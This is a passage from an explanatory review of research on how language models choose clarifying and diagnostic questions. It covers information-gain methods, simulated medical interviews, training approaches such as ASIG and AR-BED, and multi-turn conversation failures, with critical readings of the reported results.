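The method improved every result. The paper's final version reports an average relative increase in success rate of 38.1% over direct prompting, while an earlier version of the abstract reported 57.8%. The 38.1% matches the average of 50 relative increases, one for each of the five models on each of the five datasets, with and without a list. In this average, Gemini's rise from 9.2% to 19.0% on FloDial counts as a 108% increase, while GPT-4's rise from 91.3% to 97.0% on DX counts as only 6%, although GPT-4's failures fell by two thirds. The average success rate rose by about 11 percentage points, from 37% to 48%.

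DX is a weak test of questioning. The conversation continues until the questioner names the right disease or runs out of turns, so a program could always succeed by naming the five diseases one after another. With the method and the list, Llama's successful conversations on DX averaged 1.0 turns. The paper's sample dialogues count the diagnosis as a turn, so Llama apparently named the disease from the patient's opening complaint without asking anything.

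For GPT-4, having the list of possible answers also mattered at least as much as the method. Direct prompting with the list did better than Uncertainty of Thoughts without it on DX and MedDG, and about equally well on FloDial. A real doctor or technician rarely starts with a short list that is sure to contain the answer.

It is unclear how much look-ahead contributed. Hu and colleagues report that the method already performed strongly when it looked only one step ahead, and improved gradually with more steps. They also compared it with a version of Tree of Thoughts, which searches several lines of reasoning. In this version, GPT-4 looked for even splits but rated the questions itself. It scored 78.0% on MedDG and 60.3% on FloDial with the list, so searching a tree for even splits accounts for part of the gain. When it searched one level deeper and used about as many tokens as Uncertainty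 of Thoughts, it averaged 86.7% on the two medical datasets, compared with 92.5% for Uncertainty of Thoughts. As with BED-LLM, choosing questions by a computed score worked better than relying on the model's own judgment.

Telling GPT-4 to explain each question before asking it lowered its success rate on MedDG from 72.3% to 20.0%. This is puzzling because chain of thought usually helped in the BED-LLM experiments. Results like this may depend heavily on the exact prompt.

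### Answers that only shift the odds

Uncertainty of Thoughts gives every hypothesis the same probability at the start. In the headache example, it would put the risk of a bleed at one in three. It also discards every hypothesis that doesn't fit an answer, although Hu and colleagues acknowledge that a patient without a fever may still have COVID-19. Some answers don't fit either branch. In one MedDG conversation, the model asked whether the patient had noticed dark stools or vomit that looked like coffee grounds. The patient hadn't vomited but hadn't looked at the stools.

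Suppose flu and a cold are equally likely, and 80% of people with flu have a fever but only 10% of people with a cold do. If the patient has no fever, Bayes' rule lowers the probability of flu from 50% to 18%. A later answer that is nine times as likely with flu as with a cold would raise it to 67%, but a method that had ruled out flu after the first answer could not reconsider it.

*CA-BED* (Arnould, Aziz and colleagues, 2026) combines this kind of updating with a conversation tree. For each question, a language model estimates the probability of each answer under every hypothesis. The method then replaces each probability P with 0.7P + 0.3, so an answer that seemed impossible under a hypothesis cuts that hypothesis's weight to 30% of its previous value rather than to zero. In the flu example, the patient's lack of fever would lower the probability of flu only to 32%, so the method would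 need more evidence to reach a confident diagnosis.

CA-BED looks two steps ahead and scores each path by the total fall in entropy. Where the model would choose a follow-up question, CA-BED uses the best follow-up's score rather than the average, so it would ask A in the worked tree. It stops when a hypothesis reaches 80% probability or the turns run out.

Arnould and colleagues tested it on the 111 common things from Hu and colleagues' version of 20 Questions and on 100 murder mysteries with five suspects each, but not on medical cases. DeepSeek-V3.2 Chat generated both the questions and the answers.

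| Method | 20 Questions | Murder mysteries |
|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting | 57.7% | 27.6% |
| Uncertainty of Thoughts | 60.4% | 29.0% |
| Uncertainty of Thoughts with softened answers | 90.1% | 33.0% |
| CA-BED | 82.9% | 46.0% |
| CA-BED with multiple-choice questions | 89.2% | 38.0% |

CA-BED beat direct prompting by an average of 21.8 percentage points. The strict version of Uncertainty of Thoughts barely beat direct prompting, but treating answers less strictly was enough to raise its success rate in 20 Questions by 30 points, to slightly above CA-BED's. In that game, most of the benefit seems to come from not discarding the right hypothesis too early. CA-BED's full probabilities helped more in the murder mysteries, where a clue may be weak evidence against several suspects.

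These results don't show how much CA-BED gains from looking ahead, because Arnould and colleagues didn't test a version that scored only the next question. BED-LLM, which also allows for uncertain answers, would have been a natural comparison.

They repeated 20 Questions with two newer small models asking the questions. CA-BED raised the success rate of GPT-5.4-nano from 28.8% to 82.0% and that of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite from 61.3% to 82.9%. So a computed score can still greatly help small models from 2026. The strongest 2026 models may need it less, as GPT-5 did in Battleship.

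In another experiment, Arnould and colleagues gave the finished conversations to DeepSeek's reasoning model and asked it for the answer. It named the murderer in 94.9% of the directly prompted conversations but only 43.0% of CA-BED's. In 20 Questions, the figures were 94.6% and 85.6%. The researchers suggest that a directly prompted questioner often tests a specific guess, which the answerer can confirm. But that questioner had solved only 27.6% of the mysteries itself, so it apparently often failed to infer the murderer from the answers it received. CA-BED's higher success rate in the mysteries is therefore poor evidence that it asked better questions.

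Conversations were 1.8 turns longer on average with CA-BED than with direct prompting. The larger drawback is the computation required, because the number of branches grows as (questions × answers) raised to the number of steps. Three questions with two answers each give 36 branches over two steps and 216 over three. CA-BED saves some computation by storing its probability estimates, which it can reuse because they don't depend on the earlier conversation. Arnould and colleagues still describe the extra time and expense as substantial.

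Multiple-choice questions shortened the average game of 20 Questions from 12.8 turns to 8.8. But they worsened the results in the murder mysteries, where the model struggled to write answer choices that didn't overlap.

### When permission to ask lowered accuracy

*MediQ* (Li, Balachandran and colleagues, 2024) turns medical exam questions into conversations. An "expert" model receives a multiple-choice question and the patient's age, gender and main complaint. At each turn, it either asks for more information or picks an answer. The "patient" is GPT-3.5, which has the full record split into single facts and replies by selecting the relevant ones. The record supported 89.1% of the statements in these replies, compared with 55.9% when GPT-3.5 answered from the record without further instructions.

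The cases came from MedQA, a large set of exam questions, and CRAFT-MD, a set of 140 skin cases. These are the accuracies on MedQA for two of the four models:

| Expert model | No patient information | Opening information only | Full record | Allowed to ask, basic prompt | Allowed to ask, best method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 46.3% | 58.5% | 84.7% | 55.1% | 60.9% |
| GPT-3.5 | 36.7% | 45.6% | 55.8% | 42.2% | 50.2% |

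With the basic prompt, both models did worse when they could ask questions than when they had to answer at once. The average relative drop across the models was 11.3%. For GPT-3.5 on MedQA, the drop was 7.4%, or 3.4 percentage points. But GPT-4 did better on both sets when it could ask, and Llama 3 70B did slightly better on the skin cases.

In most cases, none of the models asked anything. When GPT-3.5 did ask, it often repeated itself or asked for something the record didn't contain, and these exchanges seem to have distracted it. When the researchers removed the repeated questions and rewrote the rest of each conversation as a paragraph about the patient, its accuracy was 5.7 points higher than the basic version's and 2.3 points higher than with the opening information alone. GPT-3.5 had therefore obtained useful information by asking, but couldn't use it well in dialogue form.

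The best method had the model explain what it knew and what was missing, then rate its confidence on a five-point scale. The model did this three times, averaged the ratings, and asked another question if the average was too low. This improved accuracy by 22.3% over the basic prompt, again in relative terms, and closed about half of the accuracy gap between having only the opening information and having the full record.

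The explanations improved the questions as well as the timing. In one case, the model noted that the patient hadn't mentioned any history of liver disease, then asked about yellow skin, abdominal pain and dark urine. Accuracy was higher when the model had such notes in its input while writing its next question. Requiring a fixed number of questions worked less well, and accuracy fell when that number was too high.

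### What final accuracy leaves out

Many MediQ cases don't require any questions. Huang and colleagues found that Qwen3 30B could answer 58% to 69% of the cases from the opening information alone and 86% to 91% with the full record, so good questions can add only about 22 to 28 points to its score. A model with more medical knowledge could score higher than another just by guessing better at the start.

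The main finding of Li, Balachandran and colleagues holds despite this objection, because they compared each model's score after asking questions with its own score from the same opening information. Comparisons between models are less reliable. With the best method, Llama 3 70B scored 60.9% on MedQA and GPT-3.5 scored 50.2%, but asking questions had added only 2.4 points to Llama's starting score and 4.6 to GPT-3.5's. Llama gained 9% of the 26 points available from the rest of the record, and GPT-3.5 gained 45% of the 10 available to it.

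This share of the possible gain is therefore a fairer measure, and it works like the recovery score that Toles and colleagues used for trivia questions. It still depends on both the quality of the questions and how well the model uses the answers, so it can't replace a check of what information the model obtained.

### Training on separate qualities of a question

A diagnostic question can fail in ways that information gain doesn't directly measure, for example by using a word the patient doesn't know. In *Aligning LLMs to Ask Good Questions A Case Study in Clinical Reasoning*, Li, Mun and colleagues (2025) divided the quality of a clinical question into six attributes. Three apply to any question, which should be clear, focused on one missing piece of information and answerable by the person who hears it. The other three are medical accuracy, relevance to the diagnosis and wording that doesn't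 lead the patient toward a particular disease.

The ALFA method started with questions from r/AskDocs, an online forum where people ask for medical advice. Llama 3.1 405B rewrote each question to be better or worse on one attribute, for example clearer or vaguer. The same model checked the rewrites, and the researchers discarded the 13.9% of pairs that hadn't changed as intended. They trained Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters to prefer the better question in each pair. In the main version, they trained one copy of the model for each attribute and averaged the copies' weights.

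The test used MediQ's simulator and had 302 multiple-choice questions based on forum posts. The trained models wrote the questions for the simulated patient, while the patient and the model making the diagnosis stayed the same.

| Training | 3B model | 8B model |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the standard version | 73.5% | 72.5% |
| Copying people's questions | 79.0% | 85.1% |
| Preferring generally better questions | 83.8% | 85.8% |
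| Preferring better questions on each attribute (ALFA) | 87.8% | 88.1% |

The paper's headline figure, a 56.6% reduction in diagnostic errors, matches the 8B model's drop from 27.5% to 11.9%. Copying human questions alone produced most of that improvement. Using separate attributes instead of one general notion of a better question added four points for the 3B model and just over two for the 8B model. With 302 cases, each score has a standard error of about two points, so the 8B difference could easily be chance.

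Some attributes may matter more than others. When the researchers left out one attribute at a time, omitting the training against leading questions lowered the 3B model's accuracy the most, from 87.8% to 81.8%. Training only on the three general attributes also gave 81.8%, while training only on the medical ones gave 86.1%.

The questions that judges preferred most didn't lead to the most accurate diagnoses. One version of the 3B model was trained to maximize a single reward that combined the attributes. GPT-4o preferred this version's questions to the untrained model's in 98% of comparisons, and medical experts preferred them in 86%. Its diagnostic accuracy was 84.4%. A version made by averaging copies trained with the same algorithm reached 86.8%, although GPT-4o preferred its questions in only 65% of comparisons.

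The simulator may explain part of this. Its patient records contain only what people on the forum asked about, so it can't usefully answer a better question that nobody there asked. Li, Mun and colleagues also report that the diagnosing model was right in only 86.75% of cases when it had all the information. That should be the ceiling, but ALFA's best scores are slightly above it. The researchers attribute this to questions that guide the model's reasoning, but the excess is small enough to be due to chance. Either way, the test leaves little room to show further improvement.

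### Counting the cost of tests

In these studies, questioning the simulated patient has no monetary cost, and an extra question uses at most one turn. Microsoft's *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025) turns 304 difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine into step-by-step encounters, in which a doctor or a model chooses what to ask, which tests to order and when to commit to a diagnosis. Unlike the earlier studies, its benchmark records the estimated medical cost as well as the accuracy of the diagnosis.

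Scoring accuracy alone rewards ordering every test that might help. In the headache example, scanning everyone always gives the right answer about a bleed, while asking about sudden pain first misses a few bleeds but costs much less overall. An accuracy score would rank scanning everyone higher, even though asking first is the better strategy once cost is counted.

Microsoft worked with physicians to design MAI-DxO, which organizes a language model's work like that of a panel of doctors. Compared with off-the-shelf models, it made more accurate diagnoses and cut estimated costs by more than half. It also had a better combination of cost and accuracy than the human physicians in the study.

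This is good evidence that organizing a model's work can improve its choice of questions and tests, because a system that merely ordered more tests would have cost more. But the comparison is between whole systems, so it doesn't separate the choice of questions from better reasoning about the results or a better decision about when to stop. The cases are also unrepresentative, because doctors tend to publish unusual or instructive ones. A system that does well on them by taking rare diseases seriously might order too many tests for ordinary patients.

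Tests also differ in many ways that a money cost doesn't capture. Huang and colleagues list effort, delay, invasiveness and risk, and suggest treating the choice of questions as a decision under a budget. Even then, an accuracy score counts every wrong diagnosis equally, so mistaking a migraine for a tension headache would lower it as much as sending home a patient with a bleed.

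## Training models to ask better questions

Developers usually train assistants partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback. Raters rank several possible next replies in a conversation, and training makes the model more likely to write the kind they prefer. This may help explain why models guess when they should ask, because a rater who judges only the next reply never sees what a question leads to. If so, better training could make a model ask good questions without any scoring procedure at the time of use.

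### What a rating of one reply misses

Suppose five people ask an assistant how long a football game lasts. Three mean American football, which has 60 minutes of play, and two mean soccer, which has 90. Replying "60 minutes" gives three of them the right answer immediately, while asking which sport they mean gives all five the right answer one turn later. Raters who have American football in mind will probably prefer the short, correct answer to a question that tells them nothing, so the guess will be rated higher if developers pool the ratings by majority.

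*Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (Zhang, Knox and Choi, 2024) suggests that this is why models such as GPT-4 often assume one reading of an ambiguous request. The paper calls this explanation speculation, and its experiments test a remedy rather than how commercial models were trained.

In their method, people state a preference only after the user has replied to the clarifying question and the model has answered. A question's score is the share of users who end up with the answer they wanted. In the football example, asking about the sport scores 5/5 and the direct answer scores 3/5. If the model asked whether the game is professional or amateur, it would still give everyone the same answer, so that question would also score 3/5. The method breaks ties in favor of answering directly, which discourages pointless questions.

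The experiments used simulated users instead of raters. The requests were real Google searches that several annotators had answered, and each distinct answer represented one user. The model wrote six candidate questions for each search. Zhang and colleagues then trained the model with direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of the better text in a pair and lowers the worse one's. For comparison, they also trained models on ratings from Starling, a reward model built from 3.8 million preferences between single replies.

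The table shows F1 scores on 1,960 test searches. F1 combines the share of the model's answers that were right with the share of the users' expected answers that it gave.

| Training | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers directly | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Copies clarifying questions written by GPT-4 | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| Also prefers questions that Starling rates higher | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
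| Also prefers questions that lead to right answers | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |

Judging questions by what followed beat the single-reply ratings by 4.4 to 5.6 points, but the timing of the judgment may not explain the whole gap. Starling, which produced the single-reply ratings, is a general reward model, while the other score uses the correct answers and comes from the same kind of trivia as the test.

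The results for unambiguous searches raise another doubt. These searches have only one expected answer, so there is nothing to clarify, yet the new method beat Starling by more on them (about 7 points) than on ambiguous searches (2.5 to 5 points). Zhang and colleagues take this to mean that clarifying questions help models recover correct answers in general. But GPT-4, which played the user, had access to the answer. Although the researchers discarded replies that contained it word for word, the remaining replies could still include hints that a real person searching for a fact usually couldn't give.

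Zhang and colleagues also trained versions that could either ask a question or answer. The Llama 2 version asked about 56% of the time and scored 24.3. Picking at random which searches got a question gave a score of 23.4, so the model had learned only a little about when a question was worth asking.

### Rewarding the whole conversation

An earlier method, *STaR-GATE* (2024), also used simulated people, with different personas. A model questioned them, and the researchers scored each question by how probable it made the right final response. They then filtered out the weaker questions and trained the model on the rest. Zhang and colleagues tried that kind of score on their searches, and for all three models it did worse than counting right answers.

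Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, extend the reward beyond one exchange. They score a reply by simulating how the conversation might continue and averaging the results:

reward(reply) = average of R over simulated continuations

R = task success − min(λ × length, 1) + judge's score

Task success compares the final product with the user's goal, for example by running tests on a program. The second term penalizes long conversations, with λ setting the size of the penalty. The judge is a language model that rates, from 0 to 1, how engaging the conversation was. A question's reward depends on the later turns, so it is high if the final document comes closer to what the user wanted and low if the question only makes the conversation longer.

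Wu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B, with GPT-4o-mini simulating the user. The table shows the quality of the final products. The document score, BLEU, measures overlap with the simulated user's target article.

| Version of Llama 3.1 8B | Document score | Code passing its tests | Math answers right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 32.2 | 9.3% | 11.0% |
| Prompted to ask questions | 35.0 | 11.0% | 12.5% |
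| CollabLLM | 36.8 | 13.0% | 16.5% |

The paper reports that task performance improved by an average of 18.5% over the better baseline. This is the mean of three relative gains, and the absolute gains are 1.8, 2 and 4 points. The judges' ratings of interactivity rose by 46.3%, but training had directly rewarded interactivity.

On the document task, Wu and colleagues also trained a version with the same reward but no simulated future turns, so that only the immediate reply counted. Versions trained with one to three simulated future turns wrote better documents and gave the user less text to read. Because the versions differed only in how many future turns the reward counted, this result is clearer evidence that judging single replies holds models back than the comparison with Starling.

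In the CollabLLM paper's user study, 201 online workers wrote documents with an anonymous assistant. Those who had CollabLLM were 17.6% more satisfied and spent 10.4% less time. These results also don't isolate the effect of clarifying questions, because a CollabLLM reply may include a draft or a suggestion as well.

### Rewarding information gain

The final result of a game gives a model sparse feedback on its questions. The model may ask ten good questions and lose through one bad guess, or win after ten poor ones. Expected information gain (EIG) can score each question separately, so several teams have used it as the training signal.

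In *Learning to Ask Informative Questions*, Mazzaccara, Testoni and Bernardi (2024) trained Llama 2-Chat 7B on 20 Questions with a list of eight candidates. To generate its own training data, the model wrote questions and predicted the answer to each one for every candidate, until a question split the list in half. The researchers paired that question, which yields one bit of information, with the rejected questions that yield less than 0.8 bits, and trained the model on 55,000 pairs with DPO.

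Because of this cutoff, the model mostly learned to avoid nearly useless questions. With eight candidates, a 2:6 split gains 0.81 bits, which passes the cutoff, so the rejected questions must have singled out one candidate or none. With four candidates left, even a 1:3 split gains 0.81 bits, so only a question with the same answer for all four counts as bad.

After this training, the model's success rate on new items from familiar categories rose from 56.7% to 68.9%, and its average successful game shortened from 7.1 questions to 5.2. Much of the improvement came from how it responded to a "no". The untrained model tended to follow a "no" with an uninformative question, while the trained one moved on to the other half of the list. Both success rates are still low, since naming the eight candidates in turn would always win.

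Training the model only on games made up of perfect questions made its questions more informative but lowered its success rate to 46.6%. Examples of what to avoid seem to have mattered, although the two versions also differed in training method.

### Information gain as a reinforcement-learning reward

A fixed set of pairs can't follow the model as its questions change. Hartmann and colleagues addressed this in July 2026 with ASIG, short for Amortised Sequential Information Gathering. From a given point in a game of 20 Questions, the model plays eight short continuations, and training makes it more likely to repeat those that earned more than the group's average. With the published settings, the reward for a continuation is

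R = α × EIG(q₁) + (r₁ + 0.9r₂ + 0.81r₃) / 2.71

The first term scores only the next question, using BED-LLM's procedure with the model's own hypotheses and predicted answers. The second term covers three turns, with r equal to 5 for a correct guess and −1 for any other question. The weight α is 0 for the first half of training and 1 afterwards, because the model rarely guessed at first.

The two terms matter at different stages of a game. Early on, no continuation is likely to find the target within three turns, so they all score −1 on the second term and differ only in expected information gain (EIG). Near the end, a correct guess outweighs any difference in EIG. Even on the third turn, a correct guess scores 0.79 on the second term, which is 1.79 more than a failure, while the largest possible EIG is 1.

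Hartmann and colleagues trained two Qwen2.5 models on 1,000 targets from 20 categories, then tested them on animals and plants, which were not among those categories. A larger Qwen model answered their questions.

| Questioner and targets | Untrained | ASIG | BED-LLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, animals | 7.6% | 21.0% | 19.2% |
| 7B, plants | 6.8% | 16.6% | 22.8% |
| 14B, animals | 35.0% | 39.2% | 26.4% |
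| 14B, plants | 11.8% | 13.6% | 21.0% |

ASIG more than doubled the smaller model's success rate, but the 14B model gained much less. A model trained with ASIG plays as fast as the untrained model, so it avoids BED-LLM's long running time. Training left both models' scores on three general benchmarks almost unchanged.

It isn't clear how much of the improvement came from the information reward. The trained 7B model made specific guesses earlier and more often, which the other half of the reward encourages. When the answer was a fir tree, the untrained model asked about leaf color, smell and fruit and ran out of turns. The trained model established that the plant was an evergreen conifer, then tried pine, cedar, spruce and fir. Hartmann and colleagues leave separating the two rewards to future work.

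### Why BED-LLM fell below the untrained model

BED-LLM scored 8.6 points lower than direct prompting on animals with the 14B model. Given the spread across five repeated runs, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The result is surprising because Choudhury and colleagues found that BED-LLM improved all six models they tested, including the small Llama 3.1 8B. Hartmann and colleagues conclude that the method isn't robust across settings, but they didn't test possible causes.

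They used their own version of BED-LLM, which drew on another researcher's public code, so it may contain an error or use different prompts. Their version also starts naming candidates when fewer than three remain, while the original waits until there is only one. With two left, the early guess is wasted if the target is neither of them.

The model's weakness can't fully explain the drop, since BED-LLM more than doubled the success rate of the weaker 7B model on the same animals. Moving from 7B to 14B raised the success rate of direct prompting by 27 points but that of BED-LLM by only 7. The larger model was apparently much better at finding animals by itself, and BED-LLM couldn't use most of that ability. BED-LLM treats its hypotheses as equally likely, so it could discard the model's good guess about the target. Counting how often the true animal was among the hypotheses would help explain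 the drop, but the paper doesn't report this.

Kriz and colleagues also found that BED-LLM did poorly with a small model, Google's Gemma 4 E4B. It did only modestly better than the model prompted to reason, and in some categories it did worse than the model without reasoning. They suggest that the method may be limited by the probabilities the model assigns to each target and to the possible answers given that target.

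An experiment in *Adaptive Elicitation of Latent Information Using Natural Language* (Wang, Zollo and colleagues, 2025) supports that suggestion. Llama 3.1 8B chose among 20 ready-made questions about a hidden object, so it couldn't fail by writing bad ones. After three questions, it had to predict the answers to others. Its accuracy on the hardest predictions was almost 15% lower when it chose by EIG than when it chose at random, so an explicit rule can do harm if the probabilities it relies on are bad enough.

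Wang and colleagues' model predicted each answer from the conversation so far. BED-LLM is similar, but it predicts each answer from a named hypothesis, which Choudhury and colleagues found to be easier for language models.

### Training the predictions and keeping the rule

Wang and colleagues fixed the probabilities and kept the explicit selection. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on past sequences of questions and answers, each from one person or object, so that it learned to predict the next answer from the earlier ones. Their version of EIG is

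EIG(q) = H(Z | answers so far) − average H(Z | answers so far and the answer to q)

where Z stands for the answers to the questions of interest. Nobody has to list hypotheses, because the method measures uncertainty about unseen answers instead. For a student who has got a decimals problem wrong, the best next question is the one whose answer would most improve predictions about the rest of the test.

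With the trained model, choosing questions by EIG beat choosing them at random. The data included a version of 20 Questions with 800 objects, 1,498 survey questions about politics and 938 mathematics problems from a tutoring service. The survey and mathematics data used recorded answers from real people rather than live conversations.

Careful selection helped most with answers that fewer than 30% of people or objects share, which Wang and colleagues analyzed separately. The relative gain over random questions was more than ten times as large for these answers as across all answers in mathematics and 20 Questions, and five times as large in the surveys. If most students can divide, for instance, a system can predict that skill without asking, but only a well-chosen question will reveal a student who can't. Looking several questions ahead did better still in every comparison.

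This method needs a bank of questions and a large record of past answers, which a tutoring service has and a general assistant mostly lacks. It also still has to score the candidate questions at every turn.

### Training the reasoning before the question

AR-BED (Kriz et al., October 2026) removes the scoring step from the conversation but doesn't rely on the trained model's own probabilities. The model, Gemma 4 E4B, writes reasoning and then a question, and the reward applies to both.

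The reward uses a fixed list of 200 animals as its hypotheses. For each animal, GPT-5 estimates how likely the answer to a question is to be yes, no or maybe, and an ordinary calculation turns these estimates into the question's EIG. After training, the model needs neither the list nor GPT-5.

Another advantage of the separation is that AR-BED's reward standard stays fixed. In ASIG, the standard shifts during training because the model being trained supplies the probabilities that determine its own reward. AR-BED's list can also include animals that the small model would rarely generate.

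AR-BED found 43.3% of the animals in the main test. These animals had not been targets in training, though they were on the list that defined the reward. It also had the highest success rate on plants, celebrities and countries, which it had never trained on. The comparisons with altered versions show what mattered:

- Reasoning without training lowered the original model's success rate in all four categories.
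- Training the questions without any reasoning helped with animals, celebrities and countries but made plants worse.
- A list of 100 mammals instead of 100 varied animals cut success on animals from 41.3% to 16.7%.
- Rewarding the information actually gained, rather than the expected gain, lowered success on animals from 43.3% to 34.0%, but raised it on celebrities from 17.3% to 23.3%.

The first result contrasts with the city game, where reasoning greatly improved the Qwen models. One possible reason is that each turn was limited to 1,024 tokens and an invalid reply lost the game, so long-winded reasoning could have caused losses by itself. Some of AR-BED's advantage over the untrained reasoner may therefore come from learning to be brief, but that can't explain its lead over the original model without reasoning.

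The mammal experiment shows how a poorly chosen list of hypotheses can train a model badly. If every hypothesis on the list is a mammal, "Is it a mammal?" gets no credit because the answer is always yes, even though it is an excellent question about animals in general. The model trained this way did badly even when the target was a mammal.

Kriz and colleagues also retrained ASIG on the same small model with the information reward alone. Without reasoning, the retrained model did no better than the original. This strengthens the suspicion that the reward for correct guesses accounted for much of Hartmann and colleagues' results, although the change of model could also explain the lack of improvement.

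#### Learning to ask for context first

Kriz and colleagues built a puzzle in which one answer is useful only for choosing the next question, like the router's make in the first section. It has 32 possible diseases and 24 tests divided into three blocks, and only one block works for a given patient. A 25th test shows which block works but nothing about the disease, so its EIG is zero.

Two copies of Qwen3 0.6B, a very small model, were trained with different rewards, one for the information gained from the next test and the other for the information gained from the next two. The second copy learned to start with the context test. This put it slightly behind after one test, with 3.1% of diseases identified against the first copy's 5.2%, but after five tests it had identified 75.0%, compared with 30.2%.

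In ordinary 20 Questions, the same change in the reward added less than 0.02 bits per question. Training a model to look ahead is worthwhile when one answer makes later questions more informative, which seldom happens when the task is to guess an animal.

### Copying a Bayesian program

The reward methods let a model find its own way to informative questions. *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe*, from November 2026, instead has Llama 3.1 8B imitate a small program that already asks them. The program is not a language model. It keeps an explicit belief, asks the question with the highest EIG and updates the belief after each answer by choosing the q that maximizes

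average of log P(answer | h) under q − KL(q, old belief)

The first term favors hypotheses that made the answer likely. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new belief has moved from the old one. If q can take any form, the result is exactly Bayes' rule. The program restricts q to a simple form, which is why the paper calls it variational. This also keeps the belief short enough to write out as text.

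The paper uses three tasks. In the first, the model may check 18 of the 24 outputs of hidden logic circuits and must deduce the rest. In the second, it asks a simulated user ten times to choose between two films, then recommends one of 40 others. The third is a word game with 40 possible words and feedback on each letter. One version of the model learned only the program's questions and final decisions, while the other also learned to write down the program's belief before acting.

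| Result | Untrained | Copies actions | Copies actions and beliefs | Program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All circuits decoded | 0% | 92.0% | 92.7% | 100% |
| User's favorite film recommended | 3.2% | 8.5% | 34.5% | 41.0% |
| Average guesses to find the word | 32.0 | 19.2 | 3.4 | 2.3 |

Writing down the belief made little difference for the circuits, where most of the final answer consists of outputs the model has already seen. It made a large difference for films, where the model must combine ten choices into an estimate of the user's taste. There, the action-only model had more trouble using answers than choosing questions. Giving it the program's better questions barely improved its recommendations, while applying a correct calculation to the answers it had collected recovered much of the lost success.

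The quality of the questions in the training examples still mattered. When the program asked random questions but kept the same beliefs, a model trained to copy its actions decoded the circuits in only 50.0% of cases. A model trained to copy Llama 3.1 70B, a larger language model, decoded none.

The trained model also beat the best published result on two of the puzzles. It got 97.4% of individual circuits right, while Gemini 2.5 Pro got 39.8%. This compares a specialized model trained on thousands of similar puzzles with a general model from 2025, so it is weak evidence of which would ask better questions on other tasks.

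Having a model write down its beliefs can introduce new errors. In about 2% of word games, the model dropped the secret word from its written list of candidates. The program's examples never included this mistake, so the model had not learned to recover from it and repeated one guess until the game ended.

### Cheap questions and narrow skills

Kriz and colleagues' trained model finished a game in 39 seconds, compared with 2,376 seconds for BED-LLM on the same small model. Training took 250 steps of about 47 seconds each, or a little over three hours. On these timings, the time saved equals the training time after about five games, not counting data preparation.

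Training is useful only if what the model learns carries over to later conversations, and the evidence on that is mixed. Transfer between versions of one game is fairly good. AR-BED, trained on animals, improved on countries. Mazzaccara and colleagues' model was trained on everyday things, and its questions about celebrities then gained 0.47 bits of information instead of 0.35, though it identified only 1.1 percentage points more of the celebrities. On longer lists of 29 varied items, its win rate rose from 17.2% to 31.0%, but its questions were slightly less informative than before training. It may have learned something about finishing a game as well as about asking questions.

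The evidence for transfer to medicine is weaker. Hartmann and colleagues tried ASIG on MediQ, the simulated medical interviews from the previous section. The 7B model's accuracy rose from 46.7% to 47.6%, and the 14B model's from 54.1% to 54.2%. The 7B model gave fewer wrong answers caused by stopping too early, but the 14B model gave slightly more.

Kriz and colleagues report bigger gains on MediQ from a separate model, which they trained on 20 Questions about diseases rather than animals, with 50 possible diagnoses in each of three specialties. The model asked a simulated patient five questions, and GPT-5 made the diagnosis from the answers. Because GPT-5 made every diagnosis, any difference must come from the questions, which was not guaranteed in the earlier medical comparisons.

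Accuracy rose from 90.5% to 94.7% on skin diseases that weren't on the training list, and from 84.8% to 90.2% in specialties outside the training. That is four more correct diagnoses out of 95 patients and five more out of 92, and the error ranges overlap. GPT-5 also gave the correct diagnosis a higher probability in both groups. These results are encouraging evidence that a game about diseases can improve medical questions, but they don't show that a game about animals can.

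*Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* ran the strictest test, training the model on two of the three puzzles and testing it on the third, in every combination. On the unfamiliar puzzle, the trained model's success rate differed from the untrained model's by no more than chance, and in one combination training did harm. Imitation had taught the model a procedure for each puzzle rather than a general way of choosing questions. AR-BED may have transferred more widely because it trained the reasoning or because of its reward, but its tests were also more similar to its training tasks.

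All of these models are small, and ASIG's gains on animals shrank from 13 points to 4 when the starting model was better. GPT-5 asked nearly optimal questions in Battleship without this training, so a strong 2026 model may benefit less from it.

A company that handles one kind of conversation many times, such as diagnosing faults in its own routers, could still benefit from a cheap model trained for that task. But its list of faults will change. With explicit selection, someone can add a new fault to the list and the next question will take it into account, whereas a trained model may keep asking questions that suited the old list until someone retrains it.

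## Requests to assistants: whether to ask, and what

A player has to ask questions to win 20 Questions, but an assistant can answer most ordinary requests immediately by guessing what the user left out. The assistant therefore has to decide whether to ask before it decides what to ask.

### What an early guess costs

Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, studied what happens when details arrive over several turns. They split complete instructions from existing tests into pieces, and a simulated user revealed at most one piece per turn. In one problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, two melt every 15 minutes, and the model must work out how long it will take him to have 60. In the split version, the user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready and supplies the numbers later. A model that answers before the user mentions the melting will say three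 hours, but the right answer is five.

The study covered 15 models, from Llama 3.1 8B to Gemini 2.5 Pro, and six kinds of task, including writing Python functions and database queries. Every model did worse when the details arrived gradually, and average performance fell from 90% to 65%. The abstract gives an average drop of 39%, but these two figures imply 28%, so the size of the effect is less certain than its direction. The models' best attempts got only slightly worse. Their reliability fell more, with a wider gap between a model's best and worst attempts at the same task.

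Laban and Hayashi found that models proposed complete solutions too early, made wrong assumptions about the missing details, and kept relying on those attempts after the user had supplied the details. Early attempts carried no direct penalty, because the conversation ended only when an attempt was right or the user had nothing left to reveal. A model could therefore guess wrong, start again with all the details, and still succeed, but the models often failed to do so.

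The experiment is weaker evidence of how well models ask questions. The simulated user kept supplying details even when the model hadn't asked for any, so a model could have done well just by waiting.

Developers' own rules let models guess a good deal. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, told them to weigh the harm a wrong assumption could do against the trouble of asking. Unless that harm would be too great or the request is too ambiguous, the model should usually attempt the task and mention what further information would help. The constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026 says that waiting for a person can take up a lot of time during a long autonomous task. It suggests that Claude find a way to put the question to someone, or make choices that are clear and reversible, and keep working in the meantime. It also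 asks for special caution before destructive actions.

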